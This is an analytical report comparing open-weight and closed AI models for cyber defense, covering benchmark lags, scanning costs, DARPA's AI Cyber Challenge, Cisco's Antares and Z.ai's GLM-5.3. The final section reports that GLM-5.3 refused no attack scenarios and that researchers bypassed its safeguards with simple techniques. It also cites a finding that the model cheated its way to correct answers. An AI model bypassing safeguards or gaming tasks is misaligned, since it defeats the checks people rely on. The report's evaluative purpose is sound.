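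UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in July that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at exploiting known software flaws. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The benchmark gives partial credit for intermediate stages, and Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

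On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the test once in ten attempts, which shows that it can finish but not how often, since its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that no publicly evaluated model could solve any of another set of long tasks at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026 and Kimi K3 followed a few months later, though it was still less reliable and less efficient than the best closed models over a long operation.

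The next version of Kimi caught up with the April jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security measures, though neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Defenders who were never admitted to Glasswing can therefore now download a model that performs on these ranges like Mythos 5, which the US government switched off in June, but attackers can download it too.

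AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards disabled to measure their maximum capability. A defender with an ordinary account gets the same models with the safeguards on, so these comparisons overstate how useful closed models are to that defender.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated a slightly longer lag in October. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks models on an index that combines many cybersecurity benchmarks. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 (the successor to GLM-5.2), scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. A separate Lyptus Research study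 using 291 tasks, reported by The Decoder, found a lag of 5.7 months.

Open models trail closed ones by less in general ability than in security work. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared models on Epoch's broader index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December.

| Estimate | Kind of test | Lag |
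|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | 70 short attack tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 291 attack tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October | Index of cybersecurity benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Three new simulated networks | 5 months, counted to the release of the weights |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | General ability | 4 months |
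| Raschka, December | General ability | 93 days |

Some of the spread comes from task length. A model that makes occasional small mistakes can pass a short test but fail a chain of 32 steps. Token budget can matter too. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of task it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. But AISI matched GLM-5.2 with the same closed models when it allowed 50 million tokens per short task, so budget alone probably does not explain the difference between AISI's two figures.

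The choice of benchmark can make the gap between open and closed models look smaller or larger than it is. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of general ability, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. It also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because evaluators who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

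Models with similar lags in months can also differ widely in capability. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, the top score among closed models rose from 157 in March to 165 in April, when Mythos Preview appeared. An open model that scored 158 and one that scored 164 would have almost the same lag, although the second would be far more capable. For planning, these measurements are only precise enough to put the lag at about half a year.

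### What attack tests leave out

Every cybersecurity lag in the table is based on attack tasks. The benchmarks behind Epoch's index mostly measure how well a model builds exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. The Last Ones has no active defenders, no security tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. These omissions could make a real difference to the results, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, considers current models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect.

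Defenders can use some of the same skill, since attackers and maintainers both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or fix it. But an attacker learns at once whether an attack has worked, while a defender who checks thousands of functions or alerts must also recognize the harmless ones and may not learn of a miss until months later.

### Finding flaws with small open models

Aisle, the security company that found flaws in Curl, tested whether defenders needed Mythos Preview to find the flaws Anthropic had showcased in April. For each flaw, according to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Aisle cut out the relevant function, added some context and asked each model to assess it in a single request, without tools. All eight models, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token and costs $0.11 per million tokens, found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD.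 Most of them failed on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, recovered the full chain of reasoning. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

Fort concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model, and that many cheap searches can beat one expensive one. Others objected that Aisle had done the hardest part before the test began. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that the models in the test were given the relevant code and hints, whereas Mythos Preview searched entire projects.

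Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this objection. Semgrep, which makes tools that scan code for flaws, ran five models eight times on each of the same two flaws. Three were closed (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and Semgrep classed the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, as open. When Semgrep gave the models the whole file, they named the right function as their main finding in only three of 80 runs. When it gave them only the FreeBSD function, the closed models recognized the flaw in all 24 runs, Qwen did so in most of its runs, and DeepSeek did clearly worse.

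The objection is therefore correct, but it also applies to closed models. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight whole-file runs, while Qwen at least mentioned the right function every time. Narrowing the search helped more than switching between these models, and Semgrep got better results when conventional code analysis picked out suspicious places before a model looked at them. The five models tested did not include Mythos Preview, so the experiment can't show how much a defender loses by not having it.

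Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, ran other frontier models through the same harness as Mythos Preview. The other models found a fair number of the same bugs, but usually stopped before combining several minor ones into a serious attack. A maintainer can often fix a bug without such an attack, but having one proves that the report is genuine and helps defenders decide which bugs to fix first.

False alarms are a more serious weakness of the small models. After a reader's challenge, Aisle showed six models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs the model still reported a flaw. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both the flawed and the repaired version. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed, and a model catches all 10 but raises a false alarm on two-thirds of the others. Of its 6,670 reports, 6,660 would be wrong. At two hours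 of checking per report and $100 an hour, each real flaw would cost more than $133,000 to confirm, even if the model were free. A repaired function looks unusually suspicious, so the false alarm rate on ordinary code should be lower, but it would have to be much lower before anyone could use such a model alone.

Closed frontier models also raise false alarms. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw a false-positive rate of about 30% using Mythos, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The rate fell as the company adapted the model to the environment it was searching.

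### The software around the model

A harness can do some of the checking that a weaker model skips. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared five open-weight models with Opus 4.7 on one well-known bug in four forms: the original source code, a rewritten version, a compiled program and a deliberately scrambled compiled program. With Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, as the only harness, every open model except GLM-5.1 did significantly worse than Opus on the harder forms. Iozzo noticed that these models wrote small programs to check their answers less readily than Opus did.

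Iozzo then added a harness that organized the analysis into short rounds, and ran each model ten times on each form of the bug. The harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. It has the same base model as the weaker GLM-5, so its advantage over GLM-5 must come from the later stages of training. The test was careful, but it covered only one bug, and the original version had evidently been in the training data of all the models. It is unknown whether the harness would help as much with an unfamiliar flaw in a large project.

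APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a workflow for discovering flaws, built on the open-source framework IronCurtain. Using Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1, the author reproduced some of the published Mythos findings and found new flaws in widely used software. This is some evidence that a defender with the skill to build such a workflow can get much more from an open model than its benchmark score suggests. The same is true of a skilled attacker, and Iozzo regards the models' unaided performance as the minimum such an attacker could achieve.

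### Investigating intrusions and alerts

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) provides the clearest sign that attack scores mislead defenders. It tested models on both attack and defense with the same harness, using 39 puzzles from hacking competitions and 31 questions about two intrusions at a fictional company. To answer the questions, the models had to search the company's logs and could pay for a few outside lookups. Each model tried every puzzle and question three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt.

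| Model | Weights | Attack puzzles solved | Investigation points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 86.4% | 73.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 76.2% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (lower limit of $0.75 on the puzzles) | Open | 43.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 9.4% | 91.4% |
| Fable 5 | Closed | 0% | 88.4% |

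DeepSeek V4 Flash beat Opus 4.8 on the attack puzzles but trailed it by 21 points on investigation. Opus refused only five of its 117 puzzle attempts, and solving those five would not have closed the gap. Refusals do explain the low puzzle scores of Fable 5, which declined every puzzle, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which declined 106 of 117 attempts. Both models did well on investigation.

Raising V4 Flash's spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 lifted its puzzle score from 76% to 86%, but doubling its limit on the investigations added less than one point. Although V4 Flash is cheaper per token than Opus, it cost more per point because it made more than 4,000 tool calls in the investigations, compared with 603 for Opus, and got fewer answers right. Opus had the lowest cost per point of any model in the study.

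Kassianik and colleagues acknowledge that the investigation scores may partly reflect memory, because the logs and questions have been public since 2017 and some models could answer many questions without looking at the logs. Refusals were rare. Fable 5 refused at some point in five of 93 attempts, and Opus in two. However, short questions about an old training exercise are much less likely to trigger a filter than the mass of live attack commands that Hugging Face submitted in July.

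Open models did better at writing detection rules, which tell a monitoring system what suspicious activity looks like. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open and seven closed models on 50 tasks. In each task, the model read a report about an attack, searched logs for traces of it and wrote a rule to catch it. GLM-5.3-flash, a small version of GLM-5.3, scored highest, with 0.74 out of 1 at a total cost of $2. The best closed model, Grok 4.6, scored 0.71 for $28, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 for $50.

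These differences are too small to rank the leaders, and in another complete run GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70. Scores also depend on the message limit. The benchmark normally stops a model after 70 messages and gives no credit for an unfinished task, which penalized several slower open models until Garg and colleagues raised the limit. They did not test the newest closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra. Still, a defender who needs detection rules has good reason to try a cheap open model first.

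Earlier closed models consistently led at telling real alerts from false ones. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested four models on sets of 100 and 35 alerts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96 of the 100 correctly and GPT-5 was nearly perfect, while an open-weight DeepSeek model and the small GPT-4o mini did worse. All four models are now old, so the size of that lead is weak evidence of how current models compare.

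How AI agents' work is organized may matter more than which model they use. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports tests on 1,247 security alerts. The existing methods it tested each missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts, and the agents often dismissed an alert because a search had returned nothing. In the study's own system, the evidence is kept in a permanent record, a separate process challenges each conclusion, and a third process decides or asks for more evidence. This system missed 3.1% of the attack-related alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts, about 229, to human analysts. A defender can build such a system around an open or a closed model.

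### What a year of scanning would cost

In AISI's price comparison, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a defender's scanning used that many tokens every hour, Opus would cost about $744,600 a year (8,760 hours × $85).

| Model | One run | One run a day for a year | One run an hour for a year |
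|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $31,025 | $744,600 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $16,790 | $402,960 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $434 | $10,424 |

A defender who scans once a day saves about $14,000 a year by choosing GLM-5.2 over Opus, which is less than the cost of the time spent evaluating and maintaining a second system. A defender who scans every hour saves about $342,000. The saving is larger when compared with the strongest models. Mythos Preview launched at five times the price of Opus 4.6, so the same hourly scans would cost about $3.7 million a year. The cost argument for open models is therefore strongest for large defenders with a lot to scan, who are also the most likely to have access to closed models.

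Cost per success is a better basis for comparison than cost per token if the cheaper model fails more often. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same kind of comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures exclude every task on which the open model sometimes failed. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the defender can recognize a failure and try again, a success costs c/p on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and the best closed model in seven, so a Kimi run would have to cost less than a seventh as much as a run of the closed model to make each success cheaper.

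Some closed models are also cheap. In the test of detection rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.65 for about $3, though that price is a lower bound because Garg and colleagues had no rate for some of its tokens. A defender who only wants to spend less may be able to do so with a closed model.

### Hosted and self-hosted open models

For open models, AISI's comparison uses the prices that Z.ai and DeepSeek advertise for their own services. A defender who uses those services sends code or logs to a Chinese company. Renting the same model from an American or European host avoids that but may change the price. Only self-hosting keeps the data away from every outside company, and it involves different kinds of costs.

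GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, which take up 753 gigabytes when stored at one byte each and about 1,500 at two bytes each. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the eight chips in Saxe's estimate have 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the one-byte version with some room for the text the model is processing. If each chip rents for an assumed $3 an hour, the machine costs 8 × $3 × 8,760 hours = $210,240 a year, whether or not it is in use. Adding one engineer at $200,000 to keep it running brings the total to about $410,000.

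That is slightly more than the $402,960 for hourly runs on the hosted version. It assumes that one machine can process 100 million tokens an hour, or nearly 28,000 a second. Much of this would be text the model has already processed, which is faster to handle, but a defender would have to test whether one machine is enough. At one run a day, self-hosting costs 24 times as much as the hosted version. A hosting company can charge less because it keeps its machines busy with many customers.

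Lower cost and confidentiality are therefore largely separate benefits. Renting a large open model is cheap, but the defender gives up confidentiality. Self-hosting keeps the data confidential but loses most or all of the saving unless the defender has a heavy, steady workload. Anyone who claims both benefits for the same defender should state how many tokens that defender uses.

Kimi K3 is even harder to run. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would need 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each, which is more memory than the eight-chip machine has. Renting the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends as a minimum would cost about $1.7 million a year at the same assumed rate. Few security teams could run the model on their own machines, even though anyone can download the weights.

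Smaller models lower this barrier for some tasks. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.68 on the detection-rule tasks, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just below Claude Opus 5. Its 27 billion parameters fit easily on a single data-center chip, so a hospital group or a regional bank could run it in-house. It is uncertain whether it would do as well on other tasks. Some developers now train small models specifically for defensive work.

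### Organizations that can use neither kind of model

Many organizations would gain little from any of these models. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call such organizations "trailing-edge". They depend on old software, employ too few security staff and are slow to install fixes, in some cases because they expect attackers to ignore them. Murphy and Stone argue that AI makes this expectation unsafe because cheaper attacks make small targets worth the effort and attackers can develop exploits sooner than before.

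The second change matters because of the patch gap, the time between a fix being published and being installed. If a clinic takes 60 days to install an update and attackers need 30 days to build an exploit for the flaw, the clinic is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the clinic is exposed for 58. A model that finds more flaws, whether open or closed, would not shorten the clinic's 60 days, but the clinic could shorten them with automatic updates or a contractor who installs patches.

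Such a clinic might still benefit indirectly if it pays a managed security provider. If a provider with 200 clients did the hourly scanning described above and switched from Opus to hosted GLM-5.2 without finding fewer problems, it would save about $342,000 a year. If it passed the full saving on, each client would save an average of about $1,700 a year.

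## Adapting models to defensive tasks: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and Cisco's Antares

A security provider that switches from Opus to GLM-5.2 to save money doesn't modify either model. Proponents of open weights argue that defenders also gain by adapting a model to a particular job. In a US government contest that ended in August 2025, seven teams were free to do this, but nearly all of them relied on unmodified closed models. A year later, Cisco released small specialized models that locate vulnerable files nearly as well as GPT-5.5 and cost less than 1% as much to run.

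### What a defender can change

A security team that has a model's weights can fine-tune it on the team's own code or logs, so that the model learns names and formats that aren't public. Fine-tuning has become cheap. Dettmers (2026), who helped build coding agents at the research institute Ai2, reports that a couple of GPU days are enough to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on a private codebase. At an assumed $3 an hour per GPU, two GPU days cost $144. A closed developer's fine-tuning service requires the customer to upload the training examples, and the developer keeps the resulting weights on its own servers.

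A team can also train a small model for one job and run it on the machine that stores the data. Developers of closed models sell small models, such as GPT-5 Nano, but run them on their own servers. Their terms generally forbid customers from training competing models on a closed model's answers, which is a problem for a security vendor that wants to sell its own model.

A stored copy of a model stays the same until its owner changes it, so an auditor can repeat a scan a year later. Developers of closed models commonly offer dated versions but eventually retire them. In *SoK*, a study of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) could still use a version of Claude from February 2025, but they had to use the closest release still available of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

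Finally, anyone with the weights can examine or train a model's internal workings, while closed services expose little of them. Some services do report token probabilities, which one contest team, Theori, used to judge how confident a model was that it had found a flaw.

### Which models the contest teams chose

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on C and Java projects in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. The systems found 54 of these and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues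 later counted 25, 12 of which the systems had patched.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per completed task, but a task could be as small as correctly judging another tool's alert. Patches cost much more. Team Atlanta, the winner, spent $103,300 and produced 31 correct patches, or about $3,300 per patch, including the cost of finding the flaws. Trail of Bits, which came second, spent about $2,100 per correct patch.

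Most of the usual reasons for wanting open weights did not apply in the final. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits, so closed models cost the teams nothing, and no team used up its allowance. The code was public, so nobody needed to hide it from a provider. The providers were partners in the contest, which made a sudden cutoff unlikely. Customization was the main advantage open models still had, and according to Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, the rules for the final allowed custom models.

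Few teams made use of that advantage. About 94% of the teams' spending on paid models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and almost all the rest went to Google. Two teams fine-tuned open models, but only Team Atlanta deployed one. Zhang and colleagues explain that training data was hard to get and the benefit of fine-tuning was uncertain, while writing better prompts for a frontier model was cheaper and more predictable.

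The donated credits biased this choice, and a team paying for its own model use might have chosen differently, though it would not have saved much. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists $82,000 for models out of a total of $359,000, so even a free model would have cut the total by at most 23%, before hosting costs. Open models were also much weaker in mid-2025 than a year later. The contest is therefore good evidence that most expert teams did not need customization at that time, but weaker evidence about defenders in 2026.

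The final scores can't show which models worked best, because they depended heavily on which teams' systems kept running. Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher, but a system that crashed early stopped both scoring and spending. Trail of Bits came second while deliberately avoiding the most expensive reasoning models. It broke the work into small, well-defined steps that mid-priced models could handle.

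### Team Atlanta's small Llama model

Team Atlanta developed its custom model in response to a failure at the semifinal. A patching agent's repairs for nginx, a popular web server, repeatedly failed to compile because the agent lacked two definitions stored elsewhere in the code. Only five of its 20 attempts compiled. When the team supplied the definitions, 18 of 20 did. The team then trained a small model to select the code to give a larger model before it writes a patch.

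*ATLANTIS* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how the team trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight Meta model with about three billion parameters. Given a crash report, the model requests relevant definitions in up to four rounds. A closed model, GPT-4.1, then writes the patch. The small model receives a reward if the patch compiles, removes the flaw and leaves the program working. It makes 12 attempts at each step, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The team used only seven flaws for training.

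Team Atlanta's *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve* reports a test on 18 flaws, in which three successive versions of the model led to sound patches for nine, 11 and 10 flaws. The team says that training improved the model's choices, but it gives no success rate for the original Llama model, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Some of the "sound" patches may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that when experts reviewed patches from two other agents that had passed every automatic check, they rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's.

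In the final, the agent that used the custom model repaired a memory flaw in Wireshark, a program for analyzing network traffic. But it was one of eight patching agents, and the system stopped as soon as any of them produced a valid patch, so Team Atlanta's victory is weak evidence that fine-tuning helps. The custom model handled only C code, and it tended to lose what it had learned earlier as it trained on new flaws. Late rule changes also left less time to train it.

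The custom model reduced the amount of code the closed model had to read, which saves money and would expose less of a private codebase. The closed model still wrote the patch, so a defender who isn't allowed to send out any code would need an open model for that step.

### Open code that depends on closed models

DARPA arranged for all seven teams to publish their systems under open-source licenses, and four did so on the day of the results. Trail of Bits (2025) offers a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop. Anyone can read, change and reuse the published code, which is a harness. But Buttercup was built around commercial models, so its users still need an account with a provider and must accept that provider's refusals and data rules. An order like the one of June 2026 could make the model unavailable even though users would still have the code.

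A defender who downloads an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 gets a capable model but no procedure for testing a patch or removing duplicate reports. Independence from closed-model providers therefore requires both the weights and a harness for these tasks.

Open code makes it easier to change models. Five of the seven systems send their requests through LiteLLM, a library that works with many providers, so a user could try an open-weight model in them. APNIC's author did this in another open framework. An open model might still do worse than a closed one in the same harness, and Zhang and colleagues propose a separate contest track to measure the difference.

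After the final, DARPA offered $1.4 million in prizes for using the systems on important software. The teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Wider use will take more work, because the systems ran on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, and volunteer maintainers need something that runs cheaply on one machine. Open harnesses can also help attackers, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt these systems to produce exploits.

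### How Cisco built Antares

Cisco designed Antares for a single step in security work. The model receives a project's code and a description of a general type of flaw, such as command injection, and returns a list of files that may contain one. It doesn't repair the flaw. To find the files, it searches for suspicious terms, reads code and tries another lead when one fails, normally with a limit of 15 commands. Earlier specialized models, such as Foundation-Sec-8B, could reason about security but could not search a codebase in this way.

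*Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes versions with 350 million, one billion and three billion parameters. All three started as open-weight Granite models from IBM, which scored almost zero on the task. Cisco first fine-tuned them on examples of security reasoning and code search. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B generated the reasoning examples. Cisco then used the same kind of reinforcement learning as Team Atlanta, rewarding the models for naming the right files in projects with known flaws. Each stage ran on one machine with eight H100 chips.

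Part of the first stage required access to the models' internals. Cisco trained each model to represent similar kinds of output in similar ways, such as directory listings from two different projects. This raised the smallest model's score after the first stage from 0.021 to 0.108. Customers of an ordinary fine-tuning service supply only examples, so they could not train a closed model this way.

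### What Cisco's test measured

Cisco tested the models on 500 tasks from 290 real projects, using a benchmark that it had also created. Precision is the share of the files a model names that are actually vulnerable, and recall is the share of the vulnerable files that it names. The main score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a flaw involves two files and a model names four files, only one of which is correct, its precision is 1/4, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 1/3. Cisco calculated each measure for every task and then averaged the scores across tasks.

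| Model or tool | Availability | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | Closed | 0.310 | 0.221 | 0.229 |
| Antares-3B | Kept by Cisco | 0.303 | 0.221 | 0.223 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | Closed | 0.305 | 0.211 | 0.221 |
| Antares-1B | Weights for approved users | 0.262 | 0.224 | 0.209 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 0.226 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 0.190 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
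| Antares-350M | Weights for approved users | 0.136 | 0.178 | 0.135 |
| Semgrep | Conventional scanner | 0.091 | 0.155 | 0.086 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open weights | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.069 |

Antares-1B has only a billion parameters, so its win over GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion, is impressive. But even the leading models had a recall of only about a fifth. Antares-1B reached an F1 of 0.843 on projects under 100 kilobytes, though only 20 tasks were that small. GPT-5.5 outperformed the Antares models on projects over 10 megabytes, which made up almost half of the benchmark.

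The test also doesn't measure false alarms on safe code, because every task contained a known flaw. The benchmark has a second phase that tests whether models recognize repaired code as safe, but Vijay and colleagues did not run it for this study. Small models did badly when Aisle gave them a repaired function, so a defender should measure Antares's false alarm rate before running it on every change to a project.

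Cisco tested OpenAI and Google models but no Claude model. Doubling the 15-command limit raised GPT-5.5's score slightly and allowing 100 commands lowered it, so the limit did not hold the model back much. However, unlike Antares, GPT-5.5 had not been trained for this exact task and format. Cisco kept the test projects out of Antares's reinforcement training, so memorized answers probably don't explain its high scores.

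Antares-3B finished all 500 tasks in about 15 minutes for less than $1, while GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost $141. The difference is 28 cents per task, far less than it costs to have an engineer check the result. The saving matters more when software filters the results and people check only a few of them. Speed and local operation may be more valuable than the saving, because a company can scan each change as a programmer makes it without sending the code to an outside provider.

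### Who can use Antares

Cisco says Antares could help universities, public bodies and small security teams that can't afford heavy use of large models. There is little evidence yet that these groups use it. Another team at Cisco tested the models before their release in July 2026, and Hugging Face counted 839 downloads of the smallest one in a month, but neither fact shows that a security team relies on Antares in its daily work. Team Atlanta's use of a fine-tuned open model in a contest is still the clearest example of deploying one on real software.

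Antares is also less open than most open-weight models. Cisco vets the people who ask to download it to keep criminals out, and it consulted US government agencies about the release, according to Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026). But the model card, *antares-350m* from Cisco's Foundation AI group, lists an Apache 2.0 license, which lets approved users pass copies to others, so the vetting may slow the model's spread but cannot control it for long.

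Cisco has not released Antares-3B and plans to build it into its own security products. The model scored only 0.014 higher than Antares-1B, and its recall was slightly lower. That difference is too small to make Antares-3B dangerous if Antares-1B is safe, so Cisco probably withheld it for commercial reasons.

### How much small models help attackers

Antares suggests a compromise between the two sides. If small specialized models gave defenders most of what they needed, developers could publish those and keep the most capable general models closed. Antares returns file names, and Cisco neither designed nor tested it to write exploits. The owner of private code can run Antares on it, but an outsider would have to steal the code first. Other specialized tools add even less attack capability. For example, Mistral's Shieldstral only screens text and images against written rules, according to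 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

On public code, attackers can use Antares as easily as defenders can. Cisco calls the models dual-use and did not train them to refuse harmful requests. Checking 10,000 public projects for each of the 147 types of flaw in the benchmark would cost an attacker about $3,000 at Cisco's upper estimate of $0.002 per task, compared with more than $400,000 using GPT-5.5. Most of the results would be useless, and the attacker would need another model or a skilled person to exploit the rest. Attackers could already use GLM-5.2 for both jobs, so Antares mainly makes the first search cheaper. The marginal risk is probably small, though Cisco has not measured it.

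### When a small model needs a strong open one

The compromise depends on someone having already published a good enough base model, and the mathematics of the training explains why. In the reinforcement learning that both Cisco and Team Atlanta used, the model makes several attempts at a task. Let rᵢ be the reward for attempt i. The training signal for that attempt is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

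If every attempt fails equally, all the rewards are the same and the model gets no signal to learn from. With 12 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹², where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This is 72% if p is 10%, but 11% if p is 1%. Team Atlanta saw long stretches of zero reward on some projects.

Cisco got around this problem by first training the Granite models on examples, many of which came from GPT-OSS-120B. That model scored only 0.069 on the benchmark, so it did not have to be as good at the task as the models it helped to train. The open weights already available were therefore enough for locating flaws in small projects. This also makes specialized models realistic for countries that cannot train frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski leave such models out of their analysis, but a government that can afford to run GLM-5.2 could probably afford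 a machine like the one Cisco used for training.

Harder tasks may need a stronger base model. On the most difficult quarter of the tasks, Antares-3B's F1 was below 0.04, which Vijay and colleagues attribute to large projects and flaws spread over several files. Longer training might not fix this if the small model almost never succeeds. A stronger open-weight model could supply better training examples or do the tasks itself, but it would also be more useful to attackers.

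Specialized models can also lose their advantage quickly. GPT-5 scored 0.048 on Cisco's benchmark and its successor GPT-5.5 scored 0.221, apparently without special training for the task. Antares-350M's training data ends in April 2025, so someone has to keep retraining it as software and attacks change. Team Atlanta's follow-up, *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, compared ten combinations of coding agents and frontier models on crashes from the DARPA final, none of which used the team's small Llama model.

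## The release of GLM-5.3 and what it gave defenders and attackers

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, much as Cisco had done with IBM's Granite models, but GLM-5.3 was a general-purpose model that could both find flaws and build attacks that exploited them. Z.ai announced it on August 14, 2026, and published the weights on August 28. Less than five months earlier, Anthropic had judged similar abilities in Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Critics had concluded that open weights mostly help the people whom closed services exclude, and the release made it possible to check that conclusion against what happened.

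### The two-week delay

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because the model's security skills had developed faster than the company expected. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, so all of the gain came from the later stages of training. Z.ai trained the model in many simulated workspaces, rewarding it for completing tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the company rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not intend it to more than double its predecessor's score at exploiting them.

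Z.ai gave selected partners the model first, while it finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. The plan resembled Project Glasswing, except that its last step was to release the weights for public download.

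Z.ai described three safeguards for GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. The first two depend on software around the model, which anyone running a private copy can leave out. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not control how people modified or used the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

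GLM-5.3's refusal training proved weak. The released model refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Researchers at Anthropic got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the techniques, but Irregular's result also suggests that the safeguards are weak.

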